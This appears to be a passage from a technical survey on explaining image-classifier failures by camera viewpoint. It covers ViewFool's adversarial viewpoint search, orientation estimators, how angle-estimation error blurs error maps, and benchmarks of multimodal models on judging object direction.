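| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 lost less than 0.04 when only one stored view remained, while TIPS lost 0.2. The comparison is inexact because the two columns use somewhat different test angles. For all seven encoders, the largest drop came between 15 and 30 degrees. Only TIPS lost more than a tenth of its starting score in a single step.

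Storing about three times as many patches raised the average score by 0.043 with four stored views, but by only 0.025 with one. Extra patches were therefore more useful when they came from several directions than from one.

The ranking of the encoders does not hold for every category. DINOv3 does badly on coat racks and guitar stands but is the only encoder that does well on sinks, and the performance of TIPS and SigLIP2 collapses on microwaves beyond 45 degrees. The researchers suspect that thin parts make coat racks difficult, but they leave open whether the cause is the shape or the data set. The poor scores on beds are partly due to annotation errors, because some ground-truth outlines leave out the headboard or include the shadow between two beds.

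An encoder can score low by misplacing the outline or by labeling the patches as another object, so the scores are not misclassification rates.

### Searching a reconstruction for failing views

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network trained on pictures of one object from known camera positions. It learns the colour and density at every point in space, so it can render the object from new positions. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched such reconstructions for views that a classifier gets wrong.

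The search looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints. It adjusts a probability distribution p(v) over three rotations and three shifts of the camera to maximise

E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p)

The first term is the classifier's average loss on views drawn from p. The second is the entropy, which rewards a wide spread. Without it, the distribution would shrink to a single point, and an engineer who placed a real camera slightly off that point might see no error. Each rotation is a·tanh(u) + b, where u is normally distributed and the tanh keeps the rotation within its allowed range. Near the middle of a full turn, a standard deviation of 0.1 in u corresponds to 18 degrees of yaw.

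Computing gradients through the renderer would have taken over 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the researchers estimated them from the classifier's outputs for 50 sampled views at each of 100 steps. Like Hamdi and Ghanem's boxes, this method needs fewer renders than a full map only when there are more than two factors, and here there are six.

The main test used 100 purchased 3D models, with a NeRF trained on 100 pictures of each. ResNet-50 labelled about 81% of those ordinary pictures correctly. With the entropy term, the search had these success rates:

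| What the camera could do | Random views that fooled ResNet-50 | Views drawn from the found region | Best view, checked on the original 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 38% | 55% | 46% |
| Rotate | 52% | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 54% | 89% | 91% |

Rotation matters much more than shifting. But the search let one rotation angle vary over 360 degrees, the second over 60 and the third over 140, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of azimuth or elevation.

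The angles are exact within the reconstruction, but the picture may differ from what a camera would record. When the camera could both shift and rotate, the best view fooled ResNet-50 for 98 of the 100 reconstructions and 91 of the original models. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the numbers were 92 and 88, compared with 91 and 77 without the entropy term. Searching for a region instead of a point therefore made the result considerably more reliable for that network.

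*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) replaces ViewFool's single bell-shaped distribution with a mixture, because high-loss viewpoints can form several separate patches that a single bell cannot describe. The seam in azimuth, where yaw jumps from 180 to −180, adds to this problem by splitting a patch centred on the back of an object into two patches at opposite ends of the search range.

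Dong and colleagues used their search to build ImageNet-V, a test set of adversarial viewpoints, and found that 40 classifiers of various designs were significantly less accurate on it. Its successor, ImageNet-V+, has 100,000 pictures of 1,000 synthetic objects. These views were chosen for causing errors, so accuracy on them measures how badly a classifier can fail rather than how often it fails in ordinary use.

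Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on such views and reported significantly better robustness to viewpoint. They also computed a certified radius, the distance a camera can move from a given viewpoint with the label guaranteed to stay the same. This radius complements an explanation by angle because it identifies views across which the label cannot change.

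### Estimating the angle from one photograph

All these methods require either controlled photography of the object or many pictures of it. For an existing collection of pickup photographs, the angle must be estimated from each picture alone. *Orient Anything* (2024) trains a network to do this using rendered 3D models, whose orientation is known. Like Shi and Tao's network, the network outputs a probability distribution instead of a single answer. The paper also takes further steps to reduce the difference between renders and photographs.

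An independent check comes from Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*, who developed a competing model. They tested Orient Anything and its second version on objects cut out of indoor scenes, and counted an estimate as correct if the total rotation error, after allowing for symmetry, was within 15 or 30 degrees. On ARKitScenes, a set of rooms with independently annotated orientations, the results were:

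| Estimator | Within 15° | Within 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Orient Anything | 18.3% | 35.8% |
| Orient Anything V2 | 19.8% | 43.3% |

For comparison, randomly guessing the azimuth of an upright, asymmetric object would put 8% of estimates within 15 degrees and 17% within 30. The estimators do better than chance, but more than half of their answers are off by over 30 degrees. Competing researchers produced these figures, and estimating angles in cluttered rooms is harder than in a photograph of one truck on a road, so the error for vehicles could be much smaller.

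Their own model works from language and depth information. On single photographs of everyday scenes, it came within 15 degrees about 32% of the time and within 30 degrees about 62%. On average, its estimates were off by 17 degrees for the object's up axis and 38 degrees for its front. The camera's elevation depends only on the angle between the up axis and the line to the camera, so the error in elevation can't exceed the error in the up axis. Elevation should therefore be easier to recover from a photograph than azimuth.

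### How an error in the angle blurs an explanation

Suppose a classifier recognises every pickup below 35 degrees of elevation and none above. The photographs are spread evenly over elevation, and the estimated elevation ê has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Among photographs with the same ê, the share of mistakes is then

Φ( (ê − 35) / s )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sharp threshold turns into a slope. A small patch of failures suffers more, because correctly classified views from outside the patch dilute it:

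| Standard deviation s | Estimated elevations over which mistakes rise from 10% to 90% | Highest share of mistakes visible for a patch 10° wide in which the classifier always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 32° to 38° | 99% |
| 5° | 29° to 41° | 68% |
| 10° | 22° to 48° | 38% |
| 15° | 16° to 54° | 26% |

Fitting the formula can still locate the 35-degree threshold, with a standard error of about half a degree for 1,000 photographs spread over the 50 degrees around it and s = 10. But we can't tell from the fit whether the classifier fails abruptly, because one that gets gradually worse between 22 and 48 degrees would produce the same curve if the angles were measured without error.

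The measured threshold also shifts when photographs are unevenly distributed across elevations. If their number falls off with elevation as exp(−e/h), most photographs with a given estimated elevation were taken from lower than the estimate, and the measured threshold moves from 35 to 35 + s²/h degrees. With h = 20, the number of photographs halves every 14 degrees, and the threshold appears at 40 degrees for s = 10 and at 46 for s = 15. An engineer who relied on the first of these figures and kept the camera below 40 degrees would still get errors.

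The calculation assumes that the angle estimator and the classifier make errors independently, but a small or blurred object can cause both to fail. If the estimator defaults to "front" when its confidence is low, the classifier's mistakes on blurred pictures will appear on the error map as front-view errors, even though few of those pictures were taken from the front. Measuring the estimator's error separately on correctly and incorrectly classified photographs would reveal this.

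### Misnaming an object and misjudging its angle

A model can classify a pickup correctly but get its direction wrong, or describe the view correctly but classify the truck as an SUV. Explanation by viewing angle is meant to account for the misclassification, and it is unreliable if the angle is wrong.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, tested how well 38 networks named rendered objects in upright and unusual orientations. All of them found the unusual orientations harder, though networks trained on very large collections lost less accuracy. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people with networks in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. People did very well when they had time to look, but most networks did not. Among the multimodal models, which handle both pictures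 and text, Gemini was an exception and was robust to unusual poses. When the pictures appeared only briefly, human accuracy fell to about the level of the networks. A human baseline for an error map should therefore state how long people saw each picture.

Judging angles is a separate skill, and the 2026 tests of multimodal models measure it directly. *Ultimate3D* asks models to choose one of eight directions in which an object faces, each covering 45 degrees, and one of three camera heights. The test pictures are photographs and synthetic images made from 3D models:

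| Model | Direction, synthetic | Direction, photographs | Height, synthetic | Height, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high thinking | 73.8% | 60.3% | 67.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 45.9% | 69.7% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% | 40.4% | 67.1% | 47.5% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

All three did worse on photographs. More thinking raised Gemini's overall accuracy on direction from 56.8% to 65.3%, but hardly changed its accuracy on height. GPT-5.5 and Gemini tended to mistake views from above for level ones, so using their answers to sort a classifier's errors would record some failures on steep views as failures on level views.

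The researchers then trained open models on their synthetic pictures and examined the errors that three of these models still made. These errors may differ from those of the commercial models, but they show where the task is difficult.

Many errors occurred near the edges of the bins. On synthetic images, azimuth accuracy fell to about 70% within 8 degrees of an edge, and elevation accuracy fell to between 54% and 59% within 5 degrees of one. Because the azimuth bins are 45 degrees wide, more than a third of all azimuths lie within 8 degrees of an edge. On PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs with annotated viewpoints, counting neighbouring bins as correct raised azimuth accuracy from about 60% to about 86%.

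In PASCAL3D+, the models had the most trouble with rear-oblique views. They recognised these 42–61% of the time, compared with 74–85% for pure side views, and often answered "left" for "back left" or "right" for "back right". If these models were used to label viewing angles, some of a classifier's failures on the rear corners of trucks would therefore be recorded as failures on their sides.

Objects with similar outlines from the front and back, such as fans, monitors and buses seen end-on, produced errors of half a turn. These made up 8–16% of the direction errors on PASCAL3D+ and affected about 3–7% of all its photographs. Even this small share can distort results for rear views, because rear views are rare. If a collection has nine front views for every rear view and 5% of azimuths are reversed, about a third of the pictures marked "rear" actually show the front. A classifier that fails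 on every rear view and no front view would then appear to fail on only 68% of rear views.

Results also vary between photograph collections. On ImageNet3D, which adds human-annotated poses to ImageNet photographs, the three trained models got the direction right only 32–34% of the time. An estimator's error therefore has to be measured on the kind of photographs it will sort.

Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, tested whether models can tell how the camera moved between two photographs of the same scene. Each question had two possible answers, and they scored the results with F1, which accounts for both missed and false answers. Guessing gets 0.50. People scored 0.91 on a sample of 40 pairs. GPT-5, the best of the multimodal models, scored 0.66 on one set of rooms and 0.64 on another, while LoFTR, which matches points between pictures and computes the geometry, scored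 0.99 and 0.92. Swapping the two pictures reverses the correct answer, but GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time. Geometry is therefore a better way to get the angles from several photographs of one truck than asking a multimodal model.

### Viewpoint coordinates inside vision models

A vision model might already contain the coordinate needed for an explanation, but the evidence so far is indirect. PoseBench found that the features of many networks reflect pose to some degree, and the encoders in the December 2025 test responded to changes of view. None of the studies discussed here identifies a single continuous azimuth coordinate inside a general-purpose vision model and traces it through a full turn.

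One could look for a viewing-angle coordinate by building a diffusion map from distances between features instead of pixels. Two pickups of different colours, seen from the same side, are far apart in pixels but may be close in features. The map would work if the features varied more with viewpoint than with paint and body shape. Classification training works against this because it rewards features that stay the same when the camera moves. MVImgNet would be a suitable test because its camera positions would show whether the recovered coordinate advances with the true angle.

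None of these studies recovers azimuth and elevation from ordinary photographs and uses them to explain a classifier's errors. The chest X-ray study comes closest, but its data set already included the direction of the beam.

People have already annotated the viewing angles in ImageNet3D, so a first attempt would not need an estimator. One could run a classifier on these photographs and plot its mistakes by azimuth and elevation. *Ultimate3D* uses 23,224 validation photographs in 186 categories, or about 125 per category. Dividing each category into 24 cells, for eight directions at three heights, would leave an average of about five photographs per cell, with fewer for steep and rear views. The map would therefore have to pool related categories, such as all road vehicles.
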